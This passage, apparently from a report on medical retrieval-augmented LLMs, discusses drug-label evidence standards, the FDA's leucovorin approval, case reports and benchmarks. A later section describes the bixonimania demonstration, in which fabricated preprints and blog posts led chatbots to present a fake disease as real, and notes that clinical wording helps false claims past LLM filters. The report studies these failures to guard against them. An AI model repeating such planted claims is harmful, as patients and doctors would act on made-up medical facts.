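| Indications | Substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies |
| Claims to be better or safer than another drug | Adequate and well-controlled studies |
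| Contraindications | A known hazard, not a theoretical one, that clearly outweighs any benefit |
| Boxed warning, the most prominent kind | Usually data from patients, but serious harm in animals can be enough |
| Warnings and precautions | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, without definite proof |
| Adverse reactions | Some basis for believing that the drug caused the effect |

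Another regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, defines an adequate and well-controlled study. Such a study needs a clear objective, a valid comparison with a control, and methods that limit bias in choosing patients and measuring results. The control can be a placebo, another dose, another drug or no treatment. Investigators can also use a historical control, comparing treated patients with what is known about earlier, untreated ones. The FDA usually reserves historical controls for special circumstances, such as diseases with a high and predictable death rate. The regulation rules out isolated case reports as evidence that a drug works. Since 1997, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a use based on one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence.

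Regulators deliberately require less evidence for a warning than for a benefit, because patients could die while investigators waited for proof. The harms in a label are therefore often less certain than the benefits. Corvadine's label might list nausea as an indication because of two randomised trials, and liver injury as a risk because four doctors reported cases after the drug went on sale. Such reports rarely show how common a harm is, or even whether the drug caused it. An LLM that stated both with the same confidence would overstate the evidence for liver injury.

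These standards apply fully only to newer labels. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) introduced the current format, but many older drugs can keep the previous one, which falls under a separate regulation that requires fewer sections.

### Leucovorin: an approval based on case reports

Even the highest standard, the one for indications, leaves room for judgement. Doctors usually give leucovorin to protect patients from methotrexate, a drug that blocks folate. GSK stopped selling its brand, Wellcovorin, in the United States in 1997, and the FDA withdrew the approval two years later at the company's request. Other companies kept selling generic versions.

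Leucovorin also helps some people with cerebral folate deficiency, in which too little folate reaches the brain. The best understood cause is a fault in the FOLR1 gene, which affects fewer than one person in a million. Without treatment, it leads to seizures, loss of movement and eventually death. The Transmitter's *The 23 studies the FDA based its expanded leucovorin label on* reports that leucovorin had been the standard treatment for 20 years, although the label didn't mention this use.

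In September 2025 the FDA announced that it had begun approving leucovorin for cerebral folate deficiency. Much of the announcement was about autism, because some people with the deficiency have autistic features. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the drug could help "hundreds of thousands of kids" with autism, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves leucovorin sNDA for hundreds, not hundreds of thousands* (2026).

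The FDA revived the approval of Wellcovorin, which GSK had given up in 1999, without a request from the company. It cited case reports on more than 40 patients with the faulty gene (Federal Register, 2025). Karst (2025), in *Did FDA's Reapproval of WELLCOVORIN Dot All of the PDUFA i's*, calls such a revival a "pretty rare occurrence". The FDA then asked GSK to apply for the new use, which the company did in November. The FDA approved the new use in March 2026, but only for patients with a confirmed FOLR1 variant.

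### The FDA's reasons

FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2026) explains how the agency reached its decision. Its staff searched the literature and found 46 patients with the faulty gene who had taken leucovorin. Three recovered completely, 27 improved substantially, nine improved partly and six didn't improve. These figures add up to 45 because the summary lists only 39 patients in its three improvement categories, although it gives the total who benefited as 40. All three patients who recovered completely had started treatment within six months of their first symptoms. Three of the six who didn't improve had waited more than 13 years.

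The regulation excludes isolated case reports, so the FDA treated its review of them as a single study with a historical control. For the control, it estimated that untreated patients stay the same or get worse, based largely on how these patients had declined before they took the drug. The FDA used folate levels in the fluid around the brain and spine as confirmatory evidence. Of the 15 patients measured before and after treatment, 12 reached normal levels.

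The reviewers acknowledged that doctors had used different doses and assessments, and that successful cases may be more likely to be published. They considered the effect large enough to outweigh these biases. They also judged a randomised trial infeasible, because the disease is so rare and leucovorin is already the standard treatment.

Their argument is fairly convincing for this disease. Even if there was one unreported patient whom leucovorin failed for every published patient, about a third of all the patients would still have recovered or improved substantially, in a disease that otherwise gets steadily worse. The case resembles insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, where the benefit was obvious without a trial. But the 65% of published patients who recovered or improved substantially is probably too high an estimate of how often the drug works that well.

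The FDA also considered a larger group, people with autistic features and antibodies that may block folate from entering the brain. For this group it had a randomised trial, reported in 2018, in which Frye and colleagues gave 48 children with autism and language problems either leucovorin or a placebo for 12 weeks. Verbal communication scores rose by 7.3 points with leucovorin and 1.7 with the placebo. The FDA still decided that the evidence didn't support approval. Its reviewers couldn't obtain the patient data, the trial took place at a single site, and the researchers hadn't grouped the children by antibody status before assigning treatments.

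The FDA was probably right to favor the case reports over the trial, even though an evidence pyramid would rank the trial higher. The trial's 95% interval for the difference in scores ran from 1.0 to 10.4 points, and the investigators had set five points as the smallest meaningful change, so the true effect could be too small to matter. Bias could also produce a difference of a few points in a language score much more easily than large improvements in a progressive, fatal disease.

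### Objections to the approval

Aaron, Sinha and Cohen (2025), in *The FDA's Leucovorin Approval*, called the decision a departure from the agency's evidentiary standards. They noted that in other disputed approvals, such as that of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, the manufacturers had at least submitted clinical trials. They warned that companies might now send the FDA case reports instead of trials, and cite leucovorin if the agency refused them. In *Experts raise concerns over lower evidentiary standard for FDA's leucovorin approval* (Craven, 2026), Reshma Ramachandran of Yale School of Medicine described the evidence as "a few dozen anecdotes of very different patients" and said the FDA seemed to have reached its conclusion before looking for evidence.

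These critics wrote before the FDA published its full review, which answers some of their points. The reviewers set rules in advance for which patients to include, confirmed the gene fault in each patient, and limited the approval to that group. The complaint about the order of events is harder to answer. Officials announced the outcome before the company had applied, and the FDA did not convene an advisory committee of outside experts.

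BioSpace's *What the leucovorin approval signals* contrasts the approval with several recent rejections of treatments for rare diseases, in which the FDA asked for more rigorous evidence. If the standard varies this much, knowing that a use is on a label gives limited information about how strong the evidence is.

Ramachandran told Craven that doctors normally trust an approved treatment because they assume the FDA has vetted it, and that approvals like this one shift the uncertainty onto doctors and patients. A medical AI system that assigns trust by source type relies on the same assumption.

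### The label now

GSK never resumed production of Wellcovorin. FDA's *GlaxoSmithKline; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application for Wellcovorin* (2026) ended the brand's approval again on 10 April, about a month after the new use was added. A GSK spokesperson called this procedural and unrelated to safety or efficacy, according to BioSpace's *GSK again pulls application for leucovorin*. Lachman Consultants' *What's All the Hubbub, Bub* (2026) explains that the generics remain approved because the FDA had already found that GSK didn't originally withdraw the brand for safety or effectiveness reasons. Hikma Pharmaceuticals' generic label, as copied on the public drug database DrugCentral, now includes the new use and the case reports behind it.

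If an operator deleted the labels of all products whose approval had been withdrawn, the system would lose the Wellcovorin label and, unless the corpus also held an updated generic label, the dose for this disease. Keeping the Wellcovorin label would preserve correct advice, but for a product that no pharmacy can order. It is better to index labels by active ingredient and check each product's approval separately.

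The leucovorin label doesn't mention autism or the antibodies. The FDA's reasons for rejecting that use are in an appendix to its review, so a system that reads only labels has no record that the agency considered the use and found the evidence insufficient. This omission matters because parents are asking about the drug. Cunningham (2026) reports in *An unproven autism drug got a boost after a White House briefing* that pharmacies dispensed more leucovorin to children after officials promoted it in 2025.

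### One label, several levels of evidence

FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), the Wellcovorin label from March, combines several kinds of evidence in one document.

| Statement in the label | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Leucovorin treats the deficiency caused by FOLR1 variants | Published case reports, with no clinical trials |
| The body absorbs large single doses poorly | Blood measurements in adults |
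| Side effects include itching, rash and breathlessness | Voluntary reports from an unknown number of users |
| It may make some epilepsy drugs less effective | Experience with folic acid, a related substance |
| Short-term use in pregnancy has shown no increase in birth defects | Limited human data, without adequate animal studies |

The label states most of these limits, but not in the sections a search is likely to retrieve. The indications section presents the new use in the same confident wording as the use with methotrexate. The statement that nobody has run a clinical trial comes much later, in section 14, on clinical studies. If the software cuts the label into passages, a question about what leucovorin treats will probably retrieve the indication without that statement.

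Section 14 covers only the new use, so the label describes no studies of leucovorin for methotrexate poisoning, which doctors have treated with the drug for decades. A program that estimated certainty from the amount of evidence in the label would wrongly rank the new use as more certain than the old one.

Dou and colleagues' method would lose the warning, because none of its headings for drugs covers clinical studies. A simple improvement would be to fetch the clinical studies section whenever the system retrieves an indication.

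A knowledge graph can also easily lose the qualifiers on a contraindication. For methotrexate poisoning, only a severe past allergic reaction rules out leucovorin, but for the gene fault, any past allergic reaction does. A graph that stored "leucovorin, contraindicated in, allergy" would wrongly rule out the drug for patients with methotrexate poisoning whose past reaction was not severe, and they might need it urgently.

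### Uses missing from the label

Leucovorin was standard care for a rare disease long before its label included that use, and labels omit accepted uses of more common treatments too. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a B grade to low-dose aspirin as prevention for pregnant women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Over-the-counter aspirin labels don't list this use and warn against taking the drug late in pregnancy unless a doctor advises it. A system restricted to labels could easily steer a high-risk patient away from a treatment that good trials support.

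Labels fall behind because a company has to apply for each new use and pay for the application. It has little reason to do so once generics have taken most of the sales. The FDA started Project Renewal to update the labels of older cancer drugs using published research. The first drug to have its label updated was capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug, in 2022. The new label included treatment after surgery for pancreatic cancer, five years after a large randomised trial supported that use. The FDA also relied on published research for leucovorin, but the research on capecitabine included randomised trials.

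For cancer drugs, adding guidelines to a corpus of labels fills much of this gap, because guideline panels can recommend off-label uses. The LLM should still flag off-label uses to the doctor, because an insurer may refuse to pay for them.

### The same drug in two countries

Two regulators can also interpret the same research differently. Ondansetron is a drug for nausea after chemotherapy. Doctors often prescribe it to pregnant women, although neither the European nor the US label includes that use. A cohort study of 1.8 million pregnancies found about three extra babies with a cleft lip or palate for every 10,000 women who took it in the first trimester. European labels cite this result and advise against using the drug in that trimester. The US label describes the published studies as inconsistent and too limited to support a conclusion.

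A system that held only one of these labels would give a confident answer without revealing the disagreement. The most useful reply would name the country whose label it cited and include the estimate of three in 10,000, a risk small enough that a woman with severe vomiting might reasonably accept it.

Products of the same drug can also differ. When Pfizer brought in leucovorin tablets from Canada, its letter to US customers compared the American and Canadian products. Even within one country, the injection and the tablets have different approved uses. AAP's page for parents, *What is leucovorin?*, lists some forms of anaemia among the drug's approved uses, which is correct for the injection, but the tablet label has no indication for anaemia.

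### Labels without approval

A drug label may belong to a product that the FDA never approved. DailyMed publishes what companies submit, including labels for homeopathic remedies and for old medicines that have stayed on the market without modern review. Phenobarbital tablets, an epilepsy treatment, have been sold this way for decades. The drug works, but no regulator has checked the label's claims against the standard for indications.

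DailyMed shows a marketing category for each product, such as an approved new drug application or an unapproved drug. A developer can filter entries by category with one line of code. Without this filter, a system that uses the whole database will give homeopathic labels the same authority as labels for approved drugs.

Many Chinese inserts for traditional medicines describe the adverse reactions as "not yet clear". This usually means nobody has studied them properly, but an LLM could easily turn it into "no known side effects". Under rules that took effect in July 2023, China's regulator is to refuse renewal to traditional medicines whose inserts still have such wording three years later. Copies of the inserts on health websites may keep the wording longer.

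### Do labels improve an LLM's answers?

Dou and colleagues tested their system on a 550-question pharmacist exam, which offers some evidence about drug labels because labels should help most with drug questions. The scores depended on how the system searched its documents.

| Search method | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary vector search | 90.5% | 86.2% |
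| Conventional knowledge graph | 82.2% | 77.3% |
| Hypergraph | 90.5% | 87.1% |

Qwen's gain of 0.2 points amounts to about one more correct answer. GPT-4o answered about 15 more questions correctly with the hypergraph and about 39 fewer with the conventional graph.

Better retrieval didn't always lead to better answers. On a sample of these questions, the hypergraph returned more complete results than ordinary vector search in 69% of cases and less complete results in 22%. Qwen still scored the same with both, probably because it could already answer most of the questions without retrieval. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained about four points when the larger model did the searching.

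The corpus also contained thousands of articles about diseases, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the drug descriptions. An exam is also a poor test of the exact, current wording that makes labels valuable. A better test would cover doses and warnings that regulators changed after the LLM's training data ended, and would count an answer as correct only if it included the label's conditions.

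### What labels answer well

Drug labels are most useful once a doctor has chosen a drug and needs to know how to use it. They list doses, contraindications and interactions in one place, often based on studies that never appeared in a journal. According to the leucovorin label, for example, the body absorbs 97% of the active form from a 25 mg dose but only 37% from a 100 mg dose, so four separate 25 mg doses deliver about 2.6 times as much as one 100 mg dose. A doctor would struggle to find this quickly in the research literature.

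Some doses are still better supported than others. For smaller patients with the gene fault, the maximum leucovorin dose is 8.5 mg per kilogram a day, which is also the highest dose reported among the 27 patients who took the drug only by mouth. Nobody has tested whether a lower maximum would work as well. Of the 20 patients with a recorded dose increase, 17 never took more than 6 mg per kilogram.

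Labels are much less useful for choosing between drugs. A company can win approval by showing that its drug beats a placebo, so most labels contain no comparison with the alternatives. Suppose corvadine's label lists drowsiness in 8% of patients and a rival's label lists it in 12%. An LLM given both passages might recommend corvadine as the less sedating drug. But the two trials may have enrolled different patients and measured drowsiness differently, which is why US labels commonly warn against comparing rates across trials. To find out which drug is less sedating, the doctor needs a trial that compared them directly, or a systematic review.

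## Case reports as a source

A builder who selects documents by type will probably leave out case reports, because they rank near the bottom of the evidence pyramid. US regulations don't accept isolated case reports as proof that a drug works. But the FDA approved leucovorin for a rare disease because of case reports, and they are often the first warning that a drug causes harm. Their value depends heavily on what the doctor wants to know.

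### What a case report is

Case reports have no comparison group, and doctors usually write them because the patient had something unusual, such as a rare disease or an unexpected drug reaction. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *MedCaseAgent* that the case should be rare or important enough to teach other doctors something new.

| Document | Which patients it covers | What a reader can calculate |
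|---|---|---|
| Patient record | One person, whether or not the case is unusual | Nothing about other patients |
| Case report | One or a few, chosen because they are unusual | Nothing about other patients |
| Case series | Several with the same disease or treatment | A proportion, if the series includes every eligible patient |
| Cohort study | A defined group followed over time, usually with a comparison | How often an outcome occurs, and how much more often after an exposure |

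Journals disagree about how many patients make a case series, but the number matters less than how the authors chose the patients. If the series of forty women who took corvadine covers every woman who took the drug at one hospital, a reader can compare its malformation rate, zero in forty babies, with the usual 3%. That comparison is invalid if the authors instead asked colleagues to send in patients who had done well.

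### Five recoveries

Suppose doctors try corvadine for hiccups that have lasted more than two days, and five case reports each describe a patient whose hiccups stopped within a week of starting the drug. If 30% of such patients recover within a week without treatment, the five reports could have appeared whether or not the drug works.

| | Corvadine is useless | Corvadine works |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who took it | 100 | 40 |
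| Share who recovered within a week | 30% | 75% |
| Patients who recovered | 30 | 30 |
| Published recoveries | 5 | 5 |
| Published failures | 0 | 0 |

The expected number of published recoveries is:

R = N × p × s

N is the number of patients who took the drug, p is the chance of recovery, and s is the share of recoveries that doctors publish, which is one in six in both columns. A reader knows only that R is 5. The denominator, N, is missing, and s is usually unknown too, because doctors have little reason to write up a patient who didn't respond. Even a reader who learned p would need a comparison group to find out that 30% of patients recover without the drug.

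Knowing how many people had taken corvadine for hiccups would make a great difference. If these five patients were the only ones, a useless drug would produce five recoveries only 0.2% of the time, while the effective one would do so 24% of the time, so the recoveries would be strong evidence for the drug. An LLM that receives five passages about five recoveries can't tell whether these were the only patients, and it may mistake the passages' agreement for confirmation.

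Timing adds to the problem because doctors tend to try an unusual treatment when a patient is at their worst, and many conditions improve from that point regardless of treatment.

Reports on a real treatment are just as hard to interpret. Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) is a brain infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems and has no proven specific drug treatment. Some doctors have tried pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that makes immune cells more active. *Clinical and magnetic resonance imaging monitoring in progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Stögbauer, Schulz-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman who did not improve after three doses, and notes that earlier reports described several successes.

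Two small series cover patients who also had HIV. In *Use of Pembrolizumab for Treatment of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, three of five patients remained stable and two died. In *Prolonged survival in HIV-associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy treated with Pembrolizumab*, three of four improved and one died. Older studies suggest that roughly half of patients with HIV and PML survive the first year on HIV drugs alone. At that rate, the chance that at least three of four patients would survive a year without pembrolizumab is about 31%. The drug may still help, but four patients are too few to support the title's claim of "prolonged survival".

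### When one patient is enough

Case reports are better evidence of harm when the harm could hardly have happened without the drug. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) describe four kinds of reaction that a single well-documented case can establish.

| What the doctor finds | Example |
|---|---|
| The drug itself in the damaged tissue | A kidney stone made of indinavir, an HIV drug |
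| An injury in a place or pattern that points to the drug | Tissue damage where chemotherapy leaked from a vein |
| A test that reproduces the reaction | A skin reaction to a patch of the drug under ultraviolet light |
| An infection with the organism in the product | Sepsis from the live bacteria in the BCG vaccine |

A case report of a stone made of indinavir doesn't need a comparison group, because a person who never took the drug can't form one. Similar reasoning supported the approval of leucovorin for a disease that doesn't improve by itself. Hiccups often stop without treatment, so a recovery after taking corvadine is very little evidence that the drug worked.

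Even a definitive case shows only that a drug can cause a harm. Aronson and Hauben point out that it takes further studies to find out how often.

### How often reported drug reactions are confirmed

Most reported reactions are harder to attribute to a drug than a kidney stone made of it. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched the 1963 issues of four major medical journals and found 47 reactions that doctors were reporting for the first time, based on patients they had seen. Venning then checked what researchers learned about each one over the next 18 years.

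Of the 47 reports, 28 were convincing when they appeared. Half of these described immediate reactions, local reactions, or known reactions to a new form of a drug. The others had supporting evidence, such as a rechallenge, in which the patient takes the drug again and the reaction returns. The other 19 reports needed verification. Researchers later verified seven of them, but 12 remained unverified.

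Overall, 74% of the reports were correct, but only 37% of those that had not been convincing at first. One of the seven was a report of a heart attack in a woman taking oral contraceptives. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it gained general acceptance only with controlled studies 13 years after the report. A system that ignored the report until then would have left out a real and serious risk.

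The 12 unverified reports may still have been correct. Eight described rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and Venning found no further published cases linked to the same drugs. These could be false alarms or real reactions that almost never happen. The other four described common problems, such as hair loss in women taking oral contraceptives. More reports of hair loss wouldn't establish whether the contraceptives were the cause, because many women lose hair without taking them.

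*Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006), a later follow-up, was more discouraging. It examined 63 suspected reactions from case reports published in five journals in 1997. By 2003, 52 of them (83%) had received no further detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. The team concluded that published case reports have limited value as warnings.

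Russmann (2006) replied in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do* that this was the wrong test. Case reports exist to raise suspicions using few resources, and other studies have to confirm them. Russmann is right that an uninvestigated suspicion is not necessarily false. But the low rate of follow-up matters for a retrieval system, because a suspicion from 1997 may still be in the corpus today with no indication that it was never checked.

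Suspicions from databases have fared no better. Regulators collect voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and researchers search them for reactions reported unusually often with one drug. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 such suspicions about 24 drugs and found no study that confirmed any of them. One was miscarriage after taking antiviral drugs, and a later cohort study found no link between the drugs and adverse birth outcomes. Loke and colleagues had allowed only a few years for confirmation, compared with Venning's 18.

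Leaving case reports out of a corpus doesn't remove their influence. In the 2006 study, 15 of the suspected reactions later appeared in the Medicines Compendium, a British collection of product information, though research had confirmed only one. A system limited to drug labels could therefore repeat a suspicion from a single case report without indicating its source.

Regulators have also withdrawn drugs because of case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best available evidence for 330 of the withdrawals (71%). The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, as better studies became more common. A withdrawal doesn't prove that the drug was at fault, and 179 of the products were withdrawn in only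 one country. But the median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and in that time a case report may have been the only warning available to doctors.

### Why case reports can crowd a corpus

Case reports are plentiful and often free to download, so a builder who loads open-access literature will collect many of them. Three research teams have counted those they could gather.

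| Collection | Case reports | How the team selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 154,872 | Open-access reports of rare or unusual cases, with full text and good images |
| Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning* | 98,994 | Free articles from 2005 to April 2025 that PubMed Central, a public archive, labels as case reports |
| Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare* | 53,617 | Open-access articles from journals that regularly publish case reports |

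None of these counts measures the share of medical literature made up of case reports. Chu and colleagues' collection is about 2% of the more than seven million PubMed articles they started with. The true share is probably higher, because they excluded reports of ordinary cases and reports without suitable images.

The supply of case reports may also grow faster in future, because Chu and colleagues have built a system, MedCaseAgent, that drafts them from a doctor's notes and images. A published case may not be about a real patient. Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* (2026) describes 138 case reports that a Canadian journal now labels as fictional.

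Case reports also resemble the questions doctors ask. A doctor might type, "29-year-old woman, nine weeks pregnant, severe vomiting despite two drugs, can I give corvadine?" A case report also typically opens with a patient's age, sex, symptoms and earlier treatments, while a guideline discusses groups of patients and sets out options. A search based on similarity may therefore rank the case report above the guideline.

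Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They wrote questions from case reports, then disguised them by changing the patient's age or ethnicity, replacing medical terms and adding unrelated illnesses. The best of 15 search methods still ranked the original report first among 53,617 for 64.3% of the questions, and in the top five for 82.9%. It succeeded partly because the questions were written from the reports. The corpus contained only case reports, so the test can't show whether case reports would outrank guidelines.

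No published study appears to have measured how often medical RAG systems retrieve case reports. A builder could find out fairly easily by running a few hundred real questions through the system and counting how many of the passages reaching the LLM come from articles the National Library of Medicine tags as case reports.

### A test for questions that guidelines don't cover

The strongest argument for keeping case reports is that guidelines don't cover every patient. Lee and colleagues interviewed ten American physicians and found that those in surgery, internal medicine and oncology often used case reports when a patient fell outside the guidelines, while those in emergency medicine and infectious disease rarely did.

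The team then built a benchmark for such situations. They removed older reports and frequently cited ones, which left 28,219, and chose 1,500 at random. GPT-5.2 extracted the sequence of events from each report, identified what was new about the case, and wrote a question that stopped just before the new step and asked what to do next. The correct answer was what the doctors in the report did. Another LLM disguised the questions, and eight physicians rated how realistic they were and whether the answers fitted. The 639 highest-rated questions became the benchmark.

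Each LLM gave free-text answers, first without documents, then with the five reports that the best search method ranked highest, and finally with the report the question was based on.

| Model | No documents | Five retrieved reports | The original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 51.8% | 77.2% | 84.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 74.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 76.7% | 86.5% |
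| MedGemma, a medical model | 37.1% | 59.8% | 78.7% |

Retrieval helped every model in the table a great deal. But the corpus always contained the report each question was based on, so the system could score well by finding that report and copying the next step. A doctor with a new patient has no such report to find. A harder and more realistic test would remove the original report and measure whether reports on similar patients still helped.

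GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, graded the answers and got the highest score. Any bias in its favour is probably small, because physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 of its grades.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark treats what the doctors did as correct. One question concerns a 57-year-old man with AIDS and PML who kept getting worse although drugs had suppressed his HIV. The expected answer is to readmit him, start pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan. An LLM that recommended pembrolizumab without the other two steps got no credit.

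The original report, *Newly diagnosed AIDS patient with cerebellar JC virus* (Alvarez-Mulett, Sepkowitz and Sepkowitz, 2023), describes how the man received a single dose of pembrolizumab as a last resort and continued to deteriorate. A new scan showed that the disease had progressed, and he went to a hospice. The report mentions the treatment and his decline in the same sentence, but the benchmark's answer includes only the treatment.

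This doesn't make the doctors' decision wrong, because they had few options and could not know the result. But a high score on this benchmark shows that an LLM can identify what doctors tried, which is different from knowing what helps. The question-writing instructions ruled out questions based on outcomes.

A low score can be misleading as well. In another case, a man was bleeding into his chest from a damaged artery. The expected answer was an urgent angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The LLM recommended an angiogram and a procedure to block the bleeding artery, and the judge marked this wrong because the procedure went beyond the expected answer. For GPT-5.2 and three other general-purpose models, more than 40% of the errors made with the original report available were of this broad kind, in which the model did a different task from the one it was asked to do.

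Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have several reasonable answers. They also warn that some case reports recommend a company's product. They kept these out of the questions but not out of the corpus, so an LLM could still repeat such a recommendation.

### Learning diagnosis from cases

Case reports are more dependable for diagnosis than for treatment. A biopsy, genetic test or culture can often confirm a diagnosis in a single patient without a comparison group. To tell whether a treatment worked, a doctor needs to know what would have happened without it.

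Wu and colleagues built a dataset, MedCaseReasoning, from case reports. They found 98,994 reports and kept those that discussed alternative diagnoses and gave enough detail to work out the diagnosis. The dataset has 14,489 cases, each with the patient's details, the final diagnosis and the doctors' reasons for it. Four physicians checked 100 of the cases and judged that 92% of the diagnoses were faithful to the report and that a reader could reasonably infer them from the patient's details.

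Doctors' reasons for a diagnosis are valuable because two diseases can look very similar. In one case, an LLM diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, in a patient who had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness. The doctors had ruled out the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse whenever the fever rose. The LLM's diagnosis did not account for these features.

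OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 47.0% of 897 test cases on a single attempt, and at least one of its ten attempts was right in 64.5% of cases. Newer models would probably do better. The effect of training on the doctors' reasoning is more relevant here. It raised the single-attempt accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.1% to 27.8%. The model also improved from 7.0% to 16.9% on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not in its training data.

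Both sets of cases are unusual by design, so these gains may not carry over to ordinary patients. Case reports are useful for learning what a disease can look like, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is, because doctors write up rare diseases far more often than common ones. An LLM that learned mainly from case reports could therefore suggest rare diseases too often.

### When an answer should use a case report

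A sensible rule is to allow case reports for questions about what is possible and exclude them for most questions about what works or how often something happens.

| The doctor's question | Use of case reports | What the answer should include |
|---|---|---|
| Could this drug have caused this reaction? | Yes, usually as a suspicion | The number of reports, the result of any rechallenge, and whether later studies confirmed the link |
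| What disease might this be? | Yes, as a possibility to check | How rare the disease is and which test would confirm it |
| What have doctors tried when guidelines and trials offer nothing? | Yes, as a precedent | The number of patients and what happened to them, including failures |
| Does this treatment work? | Only if untreated patients have a known, predictable course | Why natural recovery is an unlikely explanation |
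| How common is this side effect, or which drug is better? | No | That the system found no suitable evidence, if that is the case |

A system could apply this rule by keeping case reports in a separate index. For a treatment question, it would search guidelines, labels and systematic reviews first, then search case reports only if it found no answer there. For a question about a suspected reaction, it would search all of these sources from the start, because a new harm may not be on the label yet.

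The system also needs to keep each treatment together with its outcome. Reports in Lee and colleagues' corpus average about 2,730 tokens, more than twice the 1,200 that Sultana and colleagues allowed for all their retrieved passages combined. If the system retrieves only the passage in which a patient starts a drug, the LLM may not receive a later passage reporting that the patient died.

For the man with PML, a useful answer would be that doctors have tried pembrolizumab in a small number of similar patients, that some improved or remained stable while others died, and that these reports had no comparison group. An answer of "Consider pembrolizumab" with a citation would omit these facts, which the doctor needs to judge the advice.

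The pregnant patient's doctor might receive the case report about a baby with a heart defect whose mother took corvadine. About one baby in a hundred has a heart defect anyway, so the system's answer should give that figure and explain that a single case can't show whether the drug was responsible. If the corpus also includes a cohort study of women who took corvadine, the answer should start with the study's results.

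## What happens when quality control is skipped

Case reports are weak evidence for most questions, but they usually describe real patients. Medical AI systems also draw on fabricated or retracted documents. Information from sound documents can also become unreliable when software splits them into passages or an LLM turns them into an answer. Grading the evidence would prevent some of these failures, but others need a different check.

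### An invented eye condition

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how false information gets into LLMs. Its supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids from looking at screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted online before peer review).

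The two preprints were full of jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". One preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding and describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals".

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a made-up disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light. Some of the questions put to chatbots named the condition, but others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes chatbots that first suggested common causes, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling those out.

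The server posted *Bixonimania* on 6 May 2024, so the April answers must have come from other material, such as the blog posts. Selecting sources by type, and accepting only guidelines and drug labels, would have excluded the blog posts and both preprints.

Ranking documents by study design would have worked badly. *Bixonimania* presents itself as a randomised controlled trial, with computer-generated randomisation and data collectors who didn't know which group each participant was in. It reports that eyelid pigmentation rose 15% in people exposed to blue light and less than 2% in the control group. An evidence pyramid would place this above a careful cohort study, and GRADE would initially rate its evidence as high certainty.

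Even without the jokes, a close reader would have found many problems in the paper. Before the trial began, the exposed group averaged 7 on a ten-point scale of pinkness and the control group averaged 4, a gap that random assignment should almost never produce. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. A rater could lower the certainty of the evidence for risk of bias, but none of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty covers a study that never took place. Because raters assume that the studies are real, someone else has to check that they are.

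Peer review didn't reliably provide that check. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper. A corpus of peer-reviewed papers could also have included bixonimania. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it, so checking for withdrawn papers would not have caught it before then.

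Bixonimania was a demonstration, and its results don't show how often false documents affect ordinary answers. The nursing website claimed in its headline that ChatGPT diagnosed the condition "to thousands", but Osmanovic Thunström gave no such figure in the interview. The condition was also an easy case for a hoaxer because nobody else had written about it, so no accurate page could contradict the false ones. A false claim about a common drug would have to compete with thousands of true ones.

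Clinical wording seems to help false claims get past LLMs' safety filters. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 LLMs. The filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language. Other researchers have shown that small amounts of false medical text in training data can degrade an LLM's answers.

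### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it finds serious errors or misconduct. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached, but a copy that an AI system downloaded before the retraction has no notice.

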